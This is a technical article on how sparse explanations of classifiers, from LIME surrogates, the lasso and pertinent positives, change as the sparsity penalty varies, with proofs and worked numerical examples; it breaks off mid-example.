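# How Sparse Explanations Change as the Sparsity Penalty Changes

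## Sparse explanations and the penalty that sets their size

A sparse explanation explains a machine-learning model's output using only a few of the model's input features, so that a person can understand it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can follow a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is shown.

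Methods that produce sparse explanations minimise the mismatch between the explanation and the model's behaviour plus a sparsity penalty, a term that grows with the size of the explanation. The strength of the penalty, λ, sets how much a feature must improve the match to be included. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so it is natural to try a range of values and compare the resulting explanations, which form a regularisation path. On some paths, features drop out one at a time as λ grows, as one would expect. On others, a feature that was absent at a weaker penalty appears at a stronger one, or a stronger penalty selects more features than a weaker one.

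### Features, baselines and masks

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each class. The input consists of features, such as a patient's age, a word or a pixel. The features in an explanation can differ from the ones the classifier uses. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains text predictions using the presence or absence of whole words, even when the classifier uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). For images, it uses super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels.

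The usual way to find out what a feature does is to remove it and see how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods in these terms. Most classifiers cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so removing a feature generally means replacing it with a zero, a default value, a blurred version of the pixel, or an average over values that the feature takes in the data. This substitute is called the removal baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the explanation. In *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, Luss and Dhurandhar (2021) trained a classifier of newsgroup posts that assigned an empty document to the group about cars. They found that they could delete every word, one by one, from a post that the classifier had put in that group without changing its class, so with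 deletion as the baseline, the smallest set of words that keeps this prediction is the empty set.

A mask holds one number per feature, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "replace with the baseline". Most methods also allow values in between, because gradient-based optimisation needs values it can adjust in small steps. On an image, a mask value of 0.5 might mean half the blur. The support of a mask, or of any list of weights, is the set of features whose value is not zero. Magnitude doesn't matter, so the support includes a feature at 0.01 as well as a feature at 1.

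### Surrogates and sufficient parts

Two kinds of explanation matter for what follows, and their values mean different things.

LIME explains a classifier's output for a single input by building a linear surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier near that input. It makes many copies of the input with random features switched off, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients, which can be negative, are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

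A sufficient explanation is a part of the input that still gets the original prediction when the rest is removed. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, look for a small region of an image that keeps the classifier's score high while everything outside it is blurred. Luss and Dhurandhar find pertinent positives by shrinking the input's feature values under a sparsity penalty. Each value is how much of the input remains, so it cannot be negative. A linear surrogate does not guarantee a sufficient explanation. Its coefficients describe how the score changes near the input, and the classifier may well assign a different class to an image containing only the super-pixels with large coefficients.

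### Penalties, budgets and cut-offs

Both kinds of explanation can come from the same template. Write u for a candidate explanation, F(u) for its loss and G(u) for its size, and minimise

F(u) + λ·G(u).

For a surrogate, F is the error in imitating the classifier. For a sufficient explanation, F measures how far the prediction falls short when u is the classifier's only input.

Size is commonly measured by the L0 norm, which counts the features in the support, or by the L1 norm, which sums the absolute values. People usually mean the count when they call an explanation sparse, but it is hard to optimise. Zhang and Li (2016), in *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ0 regularization and its penalty problem*, note that finding the sparsest linear fit within a given error is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The L1 norm is easier to optimise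 and also pushes values to exactly zero, so it is often used instead. The two measures are equal for a mask made only of zeros and ones, but otherwise they can rank explanations in opposite orders. One feature at 1 has an L1 norm of 1, while ten features at 0.05 have an L1 norm of 0.5, so the second explanation is half the size of the first by the L1 norm but ten times its size by the count.

Some methods cap an explanation's size with a budget instead of penalizing it. In LIME, the user sets a limit K on the number of words. Ribeiro and colleagues write this limit as a penalty that is zero up to K features and infinite beyond, but in practice they approximate it by picking K features from the path of the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) and then refitting the weights without the penalty. Fong and colleagues moved from a penalty to a budget because an earlier objective for image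 masks combined the classifier's score, the area of the mask and the irregularity of its shape, which have no common unit. Changing the weights on these terms gave different masks and no clear way to compare them. Fixing the area at, say, 10% of the image at least gives each mask a label that a reader can interpret.

Penalising the number of features can give different explanations from setting a budget for it. Suppose the best achievable loss is 10 with no features, 9 with one, 4 with two and 3 with three, as might happen when two words matter only in combination. A budget of one feature selects the best single feature, but no value of λ does. The penalised solution has three features when λ is below 1, two when it is between 1 and 3, and none when it is above 3. *Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ0-regularized least-squares* (2014) gives the general result for linear least squares. Every penalised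 solution also solves some budgeted problem, but the reverse can fail because a penalty reaches only the points on the convex envelope of the trade-off between loss and count. A penalty path can therefore skip sizes even when the solver works correctly.

A third way to set an explanation's size is to score every feature once, sort the features by score, and show only those above a cut-off. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025), which explains a classifier for an eye disease of premature infants, uses both a budget and a cut-off. Its optimisation caps the mask at half of the image's non-zero pixels, and its pictures then show only the top 5% of pixels by mask value. Lowering the cut-off from 5% to 2% can only remove pixels, but changing the budget means solving a new optimisation problem, which may rank different pixels highest.

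### Four things that "smooth" can mean

Writers on explanation paths like to call a good path smooth, and the word covers several properties. Luss and Dhurandhar use it for a series in which each image highlights a subset of what the last one highlighted, for a series whose neighbouring members lie close together, and for LIME's series, whose feature counts fall steadily. Four properties need separate names:

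1. The values change continuously: a small enough change in λ changes the explanation's values as little as one likes. The opposite is a jump, a change that does not shrink however small the step in λ.
2. The count never rises as λ grows.
3. The supports are nested, so every feature of a sparser explanation also belongs to every denser one.
4. The prediction is kept, in that each explanation on the path, used alone as input, still gets the original class.

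Nesting implies that the number of features never rises as λ increases, but few other properties of a path imply one another. A continuous path can break nesting if one feature's weight falls gradually to zero while another's rises from zero. A nested path can drop twenty features at a single value of λ. The number of features can also fall steadily while the retained features no longer reproduce the original prediction. When Luss and Dhurandhar ran LIME at four sparsity settings on 95 photographs of faces, the average explanation shrank smoothly from 161.7 features to 5.6, but most of the sparse explanations were not sufficient. The retained features alone reproduced the original prediction for 52.1% of the photographs at the densest setting and 26.6% at the sparsest.

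We also can't observe continuity directly. A path computed at four penalty settings gives only four points, so a large difference between two of them may be a jump or just a steep slope. Determining which requires a finer grid of settings or an argument about the objective.

The smoothness of a mask across neighbouring pixels is separate from how smoothly the mask changes with λ. Sunger and colleagues penalise total variation, which adds up the differences between adjacent rows and between adjacent columns of the mask, and Fong and colleagues restrict their search to masks that change gradually over the image. Both methods shape the explanation at a single λ. A mask could be one soft-edged blob at every λ and still jump from an eye to the mouth between two settings, while a mask of scattered pixels could fade out gradually.

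### What a stronger penalty guarantees

If the solver finds an exact global minimum at each penalty strength λ, the penalised quantity G cannot rise as λ rises.

Take two strengths, λ₁ < λ₂, with minimisers u₁ and u₂. Each is at least as good as the other on its own objective:

F(u₁) + λ₁G(u₁) ≤ F(u₂) + λ₁G(u₂)

F(u₂) + λ₂G(u₂) ≤ F(u₁) + λ₂G(u₁)

Add the two lines. The losses cancel, and what remains rearranges to

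(λ₂ − λ₁)·(G(u₂) − G(u₁)) ≤ 0.

The first factor is positive, so G(u₂) ≤ G(u₁). Putting this back into the first line gives F(u₁) ≤ F(u₂), so the loss cannot fall.

The proof requires only that F be finite at the two minimisers, so F may be the error of a linear fit or the output of a deep network, convex or not. In *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024) prove the result for arbitrary F and G on an arbitrary set, including when several explanations tie for the minimum. In that case, the largest minimiser at λ₂ is no larger than the smallest at λ₁. They also show that tied explanations can differ in size at no more than countably many values of λ. In the example with losses 10, 9, 4 and 3, one such value is λ = 3, where two features and no features both give a penalised loss of 10.

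People who work on inverse problems already know all of this. *Variational Regularization Theory Based on Image Space Approximation Rates* (2020) lists the result and its companion about the loss as "elementary facts". Stronger conclusions need further assumptions. For linear regression with squared error and an L1 penalty, *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) derives the same two inequalities and also shows that the mean squared change in the fitted values is at most the increase in loss. This additional bound relies on the problem being convex, which does not hold for a neural network.

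### What it leaves open

The guarantee that size cannot rise as λ increases applies only to G, the measure of size being penalized. Under an L1 penalty, the L1 norm cannot rise, but the number of features can. Suppose the serious candidates are one feature at value 1, with loss 0; three other features at 0.2 each, with loss 0.1; and the empty explanation, with loss 1. The objective is λ for the single feature, 0.1 + 0.6λ for the trio, and 1 for the empty explanation, so the trio is the exact global minimum for λ between 0.25 and 1.5, with the single feature optimal below that range and the empty explanation above it. When λ passes 0.25, the solution jumps from the single feature to the trio, which shares no features with it. The L1 norm drops from 1 to 0.6, as the guarantee requires, while the number of features rises from one to three.

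Penalising the number of features directly keeps that number from rising as the penalty grows, but the selected features can still change. Zhang and Li prove that for linear fits the set of exact solutions stays the same over whole intervals of the penalty weight and changes abruptly at only finitely many values. Nothing in the objective requires a two-feature explanation to use only features from the three-feature explanation that preceded it at a lower penalty.

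Exactness is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Each inequality in the proof compares one minimiser with the other, and a solver stuck in a local minimum gives no such comparison. If both solutions come within ε of the best objective value, the same addition gives

G(u₂) − G(u₁) ≤ 2ε / (λ₂ − λ₁),

so the size may rise a little, and the room for a rise grows as the two strengths get closer. A solver error that does no harm on a coarse grid of penalties can scramble the order on a fine one. For local minima ε may be large, and no one knows how large. Fornasier and colleagues do have a theorem about critical points, the places where a gradient method can come to rest, but it concerns ties between critical points with equal objective values. It also requires a differentiable penalty, which the L1 norm is not.

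The proof also assumes that the rest of the objective stays fixed as λ changes. If the loss has its own weight c, only the ratio λ/c matters, so doubling λ while multiplying c by ten weakens the penalty relative to the loss. The objective for pertinent positives has weights on the loss, the L1 norm and a squared norm, and the guarantee holds for the L1 norm only if the other two weights stay fixed. For surrogates, the loss depends on the neighbourhood from which the altered copies are drawn. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, shrank that neighbourhood in a two-feature example and saw one coefficient change from positive to negative. Even at a constant radius, drawing new copies for each λ changes F slightly.

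Luss and Dhurandhar report that for pertinent positives, a higher sparsity setting sometimes gives a denser explanation. This does not contradict the theorem, because they penalise the L1 norm but count features, and because their solver works on a neural network and may not find the minimum. We cannot tell from the feature counts alone which of these is responsible. If the L1 norm itself rose with the sparsity setting while the other weights in the objective stayed fixed, that would point to the solver.

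## Linear surrogates: continuous values, changing features

For linear surrogates, the lasso is a convex problem, so a program can find its exact minimum at every λ. When that minimum is unique, the coefficients change continuously with λ. Even with exact solutions, though, a feature can leave the explanation when the penalty gets weaker, and the one-feature explanation can have no features in common with the two-feature one.

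### When a feature enters

Write y for the classifier's outputs on the altered copies of the input, X for a matrix with one column x_j per feature, and b for the surrogate's coefficients. The lasso minimises

½‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁.

LIME's extra weight for close copies fits this form too, since it amounts to multiplying each row of X and y by the square root of that copy's weight. To keep the algebra short, suppose that y and every column have mean zero and that every column has length one. The product x_j·x_k is then the correlation between two features. With r = y − Xb for the residual, Mairal and Yu (2012), in *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path*, state the conditions that identify a minimum:

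x_j·r = λ·sign(b_j) if b_j ≠ 0

|x_j·r| ≤ λ if b_j = 0

The conditions come from comparing how a small change in a coefficient affects the squared-error term and the penalty. Raising a positive b_j by a tiny δ lowers the squared-error term by about δ·(x_j·r) and raises the penalty by δ·λ. At a minimum these two changes must cancel, because otherwise a small change in b_j would lower the total. A coefficient stays at zero as long as a small step away from zero would lower the squared-error term by no more than it raises the penalty. Because the problem is convex, any b that meets these conditions is a global minimum.

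If no two features are correlated, the conditions can be solved separately for each feature. With c_j = x_j·y, the product x_j·r is c_j − b_j, and the solution is soft-thresholding, which moves c_j towards zero by λ and sets it to zero if it would cross. A feature is then in the support exactly when |c_j| is larger than λ. As the penalty weakens, features enter in decreasing order of |c_j| and never leave, so the supports are nested, and no coefficient shrinks in magnitude.

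### Why the path bends but does not jump

Correlated features have to share the work of fitting y, so their coefficients depend on one another. Let J be the support and s the list of its signs. The optimality conditions for the features in J are linear equations, and their solution is

b_J = (X_JᵀX_J)⁻¹(X_Jᵀy − λs).

The lasso coefficients change linearly with λ as long as the set of nonzero coefficients and their signs stay the same. Mairal and Yu prove that if the same pattern of signs occurs at two values of λ, the path is linear between them. With p features there are at most 3^p patterns of plus, minus and zero, so the path has finitely many linear pieces.

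We still need to show that the pieces meet. As the penalty approaches a breakpoint from above or below, the limit of b satisfies the optimality conditions at the breakpoint. If only one b satisfies them, the two limits are equal and the path is continuous there.

Continuity depends on the solution being unique, which holds when the columns whose correlation with the residual has absolute value λ are linearly independent. This condition fails if two such columns are identical, as when two words are always removed together in the altered copies. Any split of a shared positive coefficient between the two words is then equally good, so a solver may return one split at one λ and a different split at the next.

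### From breakpoint to breakpoint

Because the pieces are straight, a program can compute the entire path without choosing a grid of penalties. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) gives an algorithm, LARS, that does this with one small modification. LARS starts at the largest |x_j·y|, the λ above which every coefficient is zero, and moves the coefficient of the feature with that value away from zero. As the coefficient grows, the feature's correlation with the residual falls. When another feature has an equally large correlation, LARS adds it and moves both coefficients so that the two correlations fall at the same rate, until a third feature's correlation is equally large, and so on.

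Plain LARS never removes a feature. The lasso version removes a feature if its coefficient reaches zero before the next feature enters, then recomputes its direction. Otherwise the coefficient would change sign while the feature's correlation with the residual kept the old sign, which the optimality conditions forbid. A formula gives the point where the next feature enters or leaves, so the algorithm can move directly to it. Mairal and Yu present the same procedure as the homotopy method. Its simple form assumes that features enter or leave one at a time.

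Efron and colleagues ran the lasso on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later. The removal rule applied once, when all ten variables were in the model. It removed one of the six blood measurements, which returned a step later. When they added squares and interactions, for 64 features in all, the lasso took 103 steps, compared with 64 for plain LARS, which lacks this rule.

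Mairal and Yu construct worst-case problems in which p features give a path with (3^p + 1)/2 straight pieces, or 88,574 for eleven features. Each feature they add makes the earlier coefficients return to zero and then grow again with the opposite signs. Ordinary data give far fewer pieces. Mairal and Yu counted 517 on a dataset with 500 features. If features entered and left one at a time and all 500 ended up in the fit, there were 508 entries and only 8 departures.

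### Three features, worked through

A single departure is enough to break nesting. Take three features of unit length, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, x₃ has correlation 0.6 with each of them, and

y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1·x₃.

One could think of x₁ and x₂ as two unrelated illnesses and of x₃ as a symptom that both can cause.

The products with y are 0.94 for x₁, 0.94 for x₂ and 1.1 for x₃. So x₃ enters first, at λ = 1.1, even though its weight in y is small and negative. While x₃ is the only active feature, its coefficient is 1.1 − λ. The correlation of x₁ with the residual is then 0.94 − 0.6·(1.1 − λ), or 0.28 + 0.6λ, which equals λ at λ = 0.7. The same holds for x₂, so x₁ and x₂ enter together.

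With all three features in the model, the linear equations give b₁ = b₂ = 1 − (10/7)λ and b₃ = (5/7)λ − 0.1. The coefficient of x₃ now shrinks as the penalty weakens and reaches zero at λ = 0.14. Below that value, x₁ and x₂ each have coefficient 0.94 − λ, and the product of x₃ with the residual is 1.2λ − 0.028. This product equals −λ at λ = 0.028/2.2, or about 0.013, where x₃ returns with a negative coefficient.

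| λ | Features | Lasso coefficients (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Refitted without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.1 | none | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1.1 to 0.7 | x₃ | (0, 0, 0.2) at λ = 0.9 | (0, 0, 1.1) |
| 0.7 to 0.14 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | (0.286, 0.286, 0.257) at λ = 0.5 | (1, 1, −0.1) |
| 0.14 to 0.013 | x₁, x₂ | (0.84, 0.84, 0) at λ = 0.1 | (0.94, 0.94, 0) |
| below 0.013 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | approaches (1, 1, −0.1) | (1, 1, −0.1) |

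The row for λ = 0.1 satisfies the optimality conditions. The product of x₁ with the residual is 0.94 − 0.84 = 0.1, which equals λ. For x₃ the product is 1.1 − 1.2 × 0.84 = 0.092, which is less than λ, so its coefficient stays at zero.

Every coefficient changes continuously along this path, but the one-feature and two-feature explanations share no features. The number of features in the explanation also falls from three to two as the penalty weakens, while the L1 norm rises, as it must, from 0.2 at λ = 0.9 to 0.83 at λ = 0.5 and 1.68 at λ = 0.1.

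A strong penalty favors x₃ because that one feature can stand in for both x₁ and x₂. Once the penalty is weak enough for the model to include both x₁ and x₂, x₃ mostly duplicates them.

### How much correlation it takes

We can test exactly whether a coefficient will shrink as λ falls. We first flip the sign of any feature with a negative coefficient, then compute G⁻¹1, where G is the matrix of correlations among the features in the support and 1 is a list of ones. The entries of G⁻¹1 are the rates at which the coefficients' magnitudes change as λ falls, so a negative entry means that the coefficient shrinks. In the example with all three features present, the rates are 1.43, 1.43 and −0.71, so the coefficient of x₃ shrinks toward zero.

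If the correlation is ρ instead of 0.6, the rate for x₃ is (1 − 2ρ)/(1 − 2ρ²). This is negative only when ρ exceeds 0.5, so some correlation is harmless here. Three features cannot have these correlations if ρ is above about 0.71.

The positive cone condition, named by Efron and colleagues, holds when all of these rates are positive for every subset of the features. The lasso and plain LARS then follow the same path, so no feature ever leaves and the supports are nested. Uncorrelated features satisfy the condition, but the diabetes data do not, as the missing blood measurement shows.

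LIME's features are columns of a mask, and their correlations come from how the program draws the masks, whatever the original data look like. Suppose that it treats all features alike, and that the weight of a copy depends only on how many features are off. Every pair of features then has the same correlation ρ, up to sampling error. For a support of k features whose signs add up to S, the rate for feature j is proportional to

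1 − ρ·s_j·S/(1 − ρ + kρ).

S has at most k elements, so this is positive whenever ρ ≥ 0. So with enough copies, however complicated the classifier is, the lasso path for such masks is nested.

This result is more reassuring than the three-feature example suggests. It applies when features mark the presence or absence of words or super-pixels, but not when the sampling scheme preserves correlations in the data, for instance by drawing a patient's age and blood pressure together. It also requires enough perturbed copies, which may be more than anyone generates in practice.

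### Asking for K features

Setting K instead of λ, as LIME's users do, brings back some of the abruptness that the lasso path avoids.

Fixing the number of features, K, may not determine a single explanation. In a slightly different example, y = 1.01·x₁ + x₂ − 0.1·x₃, x₁ and x₂ no longer tie. As λ falls, x₁ enters at 0.716 and x₂ at 0.7, and between those values the explanation consists of x₁ and x₃. At lower λ, after x₃ has left, it consists of x₁ and x₂. A program that starts from the sparse end and stops as soon as it has two features therefore returns x₁ and x₃, while one that starts from the dense end and removes features until two remain returns x₁ and x₂. The algorithm that *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) proposes for stabilising LIME starts from the sparse end.

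LIME's final refit makes the values jump too. The last column of the table gives the refitted coefficients for the original example. At λ = 0.7, the lasso coefficient of x₃ passes continuously through 0.4, but the refitted coefficient drops from 1.1 to −0.1. A reader who compares the explanations on either side of that point sees the strongest feature turn into a weak one with the opposite sign. Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Rejoinder to "Least angle regression" by Efron et al*, praise LARS for blending new variables in smoothly where classical forward selection adds them discontinuously, but refitting loses this smoothness.

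Refitting still makes sense because the penalty biases every coefficient towards zero, and a weight of 0.2 for x₃ is hard to interpret when it depends on λ being 0.9. But although the lasso's coefficients change continuously with λ, the weights LIME reports after refitting do not.

### Changing the neighbourhood as well

Poyiadzi and colleagues computed lasso paths for neighbourhoods of several radii around an input, using a diabetes dataset with its target split at the median into two classes. As the radius shrank, the surrogates along the path tended to become more accurate and to have fewer non-zero coefficients at the strong-penalty end. One would hope for this, since a smaller region of the classifier's surface is closer to a plane and needs fewer features to describe.

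Their surrogate was a logistic regression, so the straight-line formula does not apply. The problem is still convex, and if the solution is unique, the path is still continuous, but it curves between breakpoints. The nesting argument for symmetric masks also fails because it relies on squared error.

Comparing explanations across radii therefore means comparing different paths. The same λ can select three features in one neighbourhood and six in another, and this difference does not come from features entering or leaving along either path.

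### Sampling noise

So far the copies have stayed fixed while λ changed. In practice, LIME draws new copies each time it runs, and that alone can change which features it selects.

Zhou and colleagues measured this by training a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data and running LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case, with 1,000 copies and five features each time. Only three features were consistently among the five, and those entered in different orders. The model, the input and K were the same in every run, so all of the variation came from the random copies. If one run with K = 5 and another with K = 4 produced a new feature in the smaller explanation, that feature could therefore have come from the random copies rather than the path.

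*OptiLIME* (2020) measures this kind of instability with two indices, one for whether repeated runs select the same features and one for whether they give the same feature the same coefficient. It then looks for the most stable setting that still fits the classifier well locally. Separate indices are useful for regularization paths too, since the coefficients can be unstable when the set of selected features is not, and vice versa.

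Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to test each entry on the lasso path. When a feature is about to enter, they compare its correlation with the residual to that of the runner-up. Call the two estimates ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, let v be the estimated variance of the difference between the two features' products with the residual, and let n be the number of copies. The entry passes if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α·√(2v/n),

where Z_α is the usual normal cut-off for a significance level α. Passing means that a fresh set of copies would probably put the same feature ahead. If the entry fails with a p-value of p, the program increases the number of copies to about n·(Z_α/Z_p)² and starts again. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.2, this would turn 1,000 copies into roughly 3,800.

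The test cannot settle a true tie. In the three-feature example, x₁ and x₂ are tied to enter at λ = 0.7, and no number of copies would separate them. Zhou and colleagues give the case of two predictors with equal coefficients as a reason to cap the number of copies. More copies would make a departure like that of x₃ reproducible but would not remove it, because it belongs to the exact solution.

Having too few copies can itself cause departures, even in a single fixed sample. One of Mairal and Yu's test problems has 1,000 features and 1,100 observations, all of them independent random numbers. The features are therefore uncorrelated in principle, and none would leave if the data were unlimited. The path they computed has 1,615 straight pieces, which implies 307 departures by the same count as before. The ratio of observations to features is extremely low in this problem, but a LIME run with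 1,000 copies of an image cut into several hundred super-pixels has a ratio not far above it.

Holding the copies fixed while λ varies removes the noise between runs, but the changes along the path then describe only that sample. Repeating the entire path on new copies shows which changes survive. Poyiadzi and colleagues did something similar across radii. In a two-feature problem, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a new draw of 200 points, to compare the drift in the average coefficient with the spread between draws.

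### How many queries a support needs

No algorithm can extract more information than the queries contain. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat the explanation as a message, each masked copy as one use of a noisy channel, and the explainer as a decoder. Naming k features out of d takes log₂ of the number of possible choices, in bits. If one query can supply at most C bits, then finding the support reliably needs more than about

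(k/C)·log₂(d/k)

queries. Below the limit, no decoder is reliable, however much computing time it has.

The sparse and dense ends of a path are not equally trustworthy, because identifying more features takes more information. Identifying one feature out of 100 takes 6.6 bits, and identifying five takes about 26. If each query carries the same amount of information, five features need about four times as many queries as one, so a sample large enough to determine the sparse explanation may leave the choice of features in the denser one partly dependent on chance.

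The lasso needs more queries than an exhaustive search to find the right features reliably. Karakaya and Ercetin compared the lasso with an exhaustive search over all pairs in simulated explanations with two active features out of twelve. Over a range of numbers of queries, the exhaustive search usually found the right pair while the lasso still often failed. In another test, they used 300 queries to explain a simple artificial model that responded only to brightness in the face region of a photograph. The explanation matched the true region well when the image had far fewer than 150 super-pixels, but the match collapsed as the number approached 300.

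These limits assume that a true sparse explanation exists and that everything the linear surrogate misses behaves like random noise. A real classifier's curvature is not random, and there may be no correct set of five features to find, however many queries are made. The limits are therefore best read as a lower bound on the difficulty. They still imply that a better optimiser cannot always make up for having too few copies.

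### Limiting the count directly

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) replace the L1 penalty with a direct limit on the number of features. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and fit a linear surrogate with at most k non-zero weights. The surrogate must exactly match the model's output at the input being explained, a requirement they call anchoring. Within these constraints, they minimise the surrogate's average squared error on samples near the input.

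In their example, a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%. With k = 2, the explanation is that a low debt ratio subtracts 3 points and a short credit history adds 11. With k = 1, anchoring would force the remaining feature to account for all 8 points, so a feature's value can change between k = 1 and k = 2 even if it appears in both explanations.

Two methods solve the problem. Mixed integer programming can certify that a solution is optimal for the sample, but not on the paper's largest problems. Iterative hard thresholding is much faster. It improves the weights in small steps, returning after each one to the nearest anchored solution with k features. The relevance error is how much the model's output is expected to vary among nearby inputs with the same weighted sum. For both methods, it is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the surrogate's squared error, where a larger σ keeps the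 samples closer to the input. For k = 5, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3.

In their experiments, both solvers had lower relevance error than LIME across the values of k they tried. LIME sometimes had lower squared error, which they attribute to the fact that it doesn't have to match the model's output at the input being explained.

The method treats each k as a separate problem, so nothing links the supports, and exact optimisation would not link them either. In the three-feature example, a search over all subsets (without anchoring) picks x₃ as the best single feature, which leaves 0.56 of y's total squared length of 1.77 unexplained. The best pair is x₁ and x₂, which leaves 0.003. Both are exact optima, so a better solver would also replace x₃ with x₁ and x₂ when k rises from 1 to 2.

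## Why separately tuned explanations of neural networks jump

The lasso's coefficients change continuously as the penalty changes because its optimization problem is convex. Finding a sufficient part of a neural network's input is not a convex problem, and solving it independently at each penalty strength produces separately tuned explanations. These can jump because of the objective, the solver, or the way the classifier combines features, and a reader cannot tell which from the explanations alone.

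### The pertinent-positive objective

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced pertinent positives as one half of a contrastive explanations method. The other half searches for features whose absence the prediction depends on. In one test, a network rated an invoice as low risk. Spending with the vendor was unusually high, the company had the vendor on its register, and the vendor had a standard business identification number. The pertinent positive consisted of the last two facts.

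Write x₀ for the input, t for its predicted class and δ for a candidate explanation. When the features are non-negative, the method searches over every δ with 0 ≤ δ ≤ x₀ in each feature and minimises

c·f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂².

The loss f compares the network's scores when δ is its only input. With P_i(δ) for the score of class i,

f(δ) = max{ max_{i≠t} P_i(δ) − P_t(δ), −κ }.

The difference inside the braces is the strongest rival class's score minus the original class's score, so it is negative when δ keeps the original class. The loss cannot fall below −κ, where κ is the margin. With κ = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 for the original class gives a loss of −0.2, while leads of 0.5 and 0.9 both give −0.5. Once the lead exceeds κ, this loss is constant and only the other terms affect the choice of δ.

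The L1 term, with strength β, pushes values to exactly zero. The squared term penalises large values more than proportionally, so it favours spreading an explanation over more pixels. For example, two pixels at 0.5 have the same L1 norm as one pixel at 1, but half the squared norm. Raising β while keeping the weight on the squared term at 1 therefore favours fewer and brighter features, even among explanations that all meet the margin.

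In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical inputs, and the term grows as δ looks less like a typical input. Dhurandhar and colleagues used this term only for handwritten digits. It can change the support even when β stays the same. In the digits they show, the pertinent positive found with the autoencoder contains all the pixels found without it, plus others. For one image of a 2, a small piece of the tail grew into a much thicker tail and a large part of the curve.

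Because δ ≤ x₀, a feature that is zero in the input can never enter the explanation, and a dim pixel cannot become brighter. The limit also restricts how sparse an explanation can be. Suppose the original class leads by δ₁ + 0.8δ₂, the margin is 1.2, and neither feature can exceed 1. Then neither feature alone can reach the margin, whatever β is.

Features can also shrink a lot without leaving the support. Luss and Dhurandhar describe a loan applicant whose oldest credit account was 207 months old. In the pertinent positive, that account's age fell to 1.1 months, while the share of accounts that had never been delinquent stayed at 94%.

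### Two explanations trade places

Even an exact solver can produce a jump. Suppose one image has three candidate explanations, with every pixel either fully on or off, so that the L1 norm equals the number of pixels that are on. This example omits the squared and autoencoder terms, sets the margin at 0.5, and measures the loss as the shortfall from that margin. Measuring the loss this way only adds a constant to f.

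Explanation A has 12 pixels and a loss of 0.10. Explanation B has 4 different pixels and a loss of 0.34. Explanation C has 8 pixels and a loss of 0.25. All three keep the class, since the original class still leads by 0.40, 0.16 and 0.25 respectively. With a penalty of λ per pixel, the totals are:

| λ | A: 0.10 + 12λ | B: 0.34 + 4λ | C: 0.25 + 8λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
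| 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The minimum is A below λ = 0.03 and B above it. At that point all twelve pixels of A disappear and four new ones appear, however finely one steps through λ. The lowest total is continuous, rising with a slope of 12 until it reaches 0.46 and a slope of 4 after that, so a plot of the objective alone would show a slight bend.

No λ selects C, because C has a lower total than A only when λ is above 0.0375 and a lower total than B only when λ is below 0.0225. A budget of eight pixels would select C.

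In a convex problem, letting pixels take intermediate values would smooth the change, since A could fade out while B fades in. The blend with A and B both at half strength has an L1 norm of 8, and convexity would hold its loss to at most 0.22, the average of the losses of A and B. At λ = 0.03, its total would then be at most 0.46. More generally, when two solutions of a convex problem tie for best, every blend of them is equally good. This isn't guaranteed for a network, whose loss need not be convex. The network may detect nothing in particular in half-bright pixels from two unrelated parts of an image, and the blend's loss may be far above that of A or B. The squared penalty favors blends, because it is smaller for a blend than the average of its values for A and B, but this effect may be too weak to matter.

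### Where the solver starts

Nobody has an efficient exact solver for the general problem. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of features is intractable, even when sufficiency is tested against a single baseline. Approximating the size of that set is also intractable. People therefore use local methods, whose results depend on the starting point.

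Dhurandhar and colleagues use FISTA, a gradient method suited to L1 penalties. Each step changes δ to reduce the other terms of the objective, shifts every value towards zero, and clips the result to the allowed range. They give the steps for the companion problem, where the search starts at δ = 0, and use a similar procedure for pertinent positives. For a pertinent positive, δ = 0 is a blank input.

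A classifier with three features is enough to show how the start matters. Let its score be

−0.5 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 3x₃ + 7x₂x₃,

where a positive score means the class in question, the input has all three features at 1, and the baseline is 0. Features 2 and 3 count against the class separately and in favour of it together, as the two words of an idiom might. Let each feature take any value from 0 to 1, ask for a score of at least 0.5, and charge one unit for each unit of shortfall and one for each unit of L1 norm.

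From a blank input, increasing x₁ raises the score at a rate of 2, while increasing x₂ or x₃ alone lowers it at a rate of 3. A method that takes small steps therefore increases x₁ until the score reaches the target at x₁ = 0.5, then stops and returns feature 1 as the explanation.

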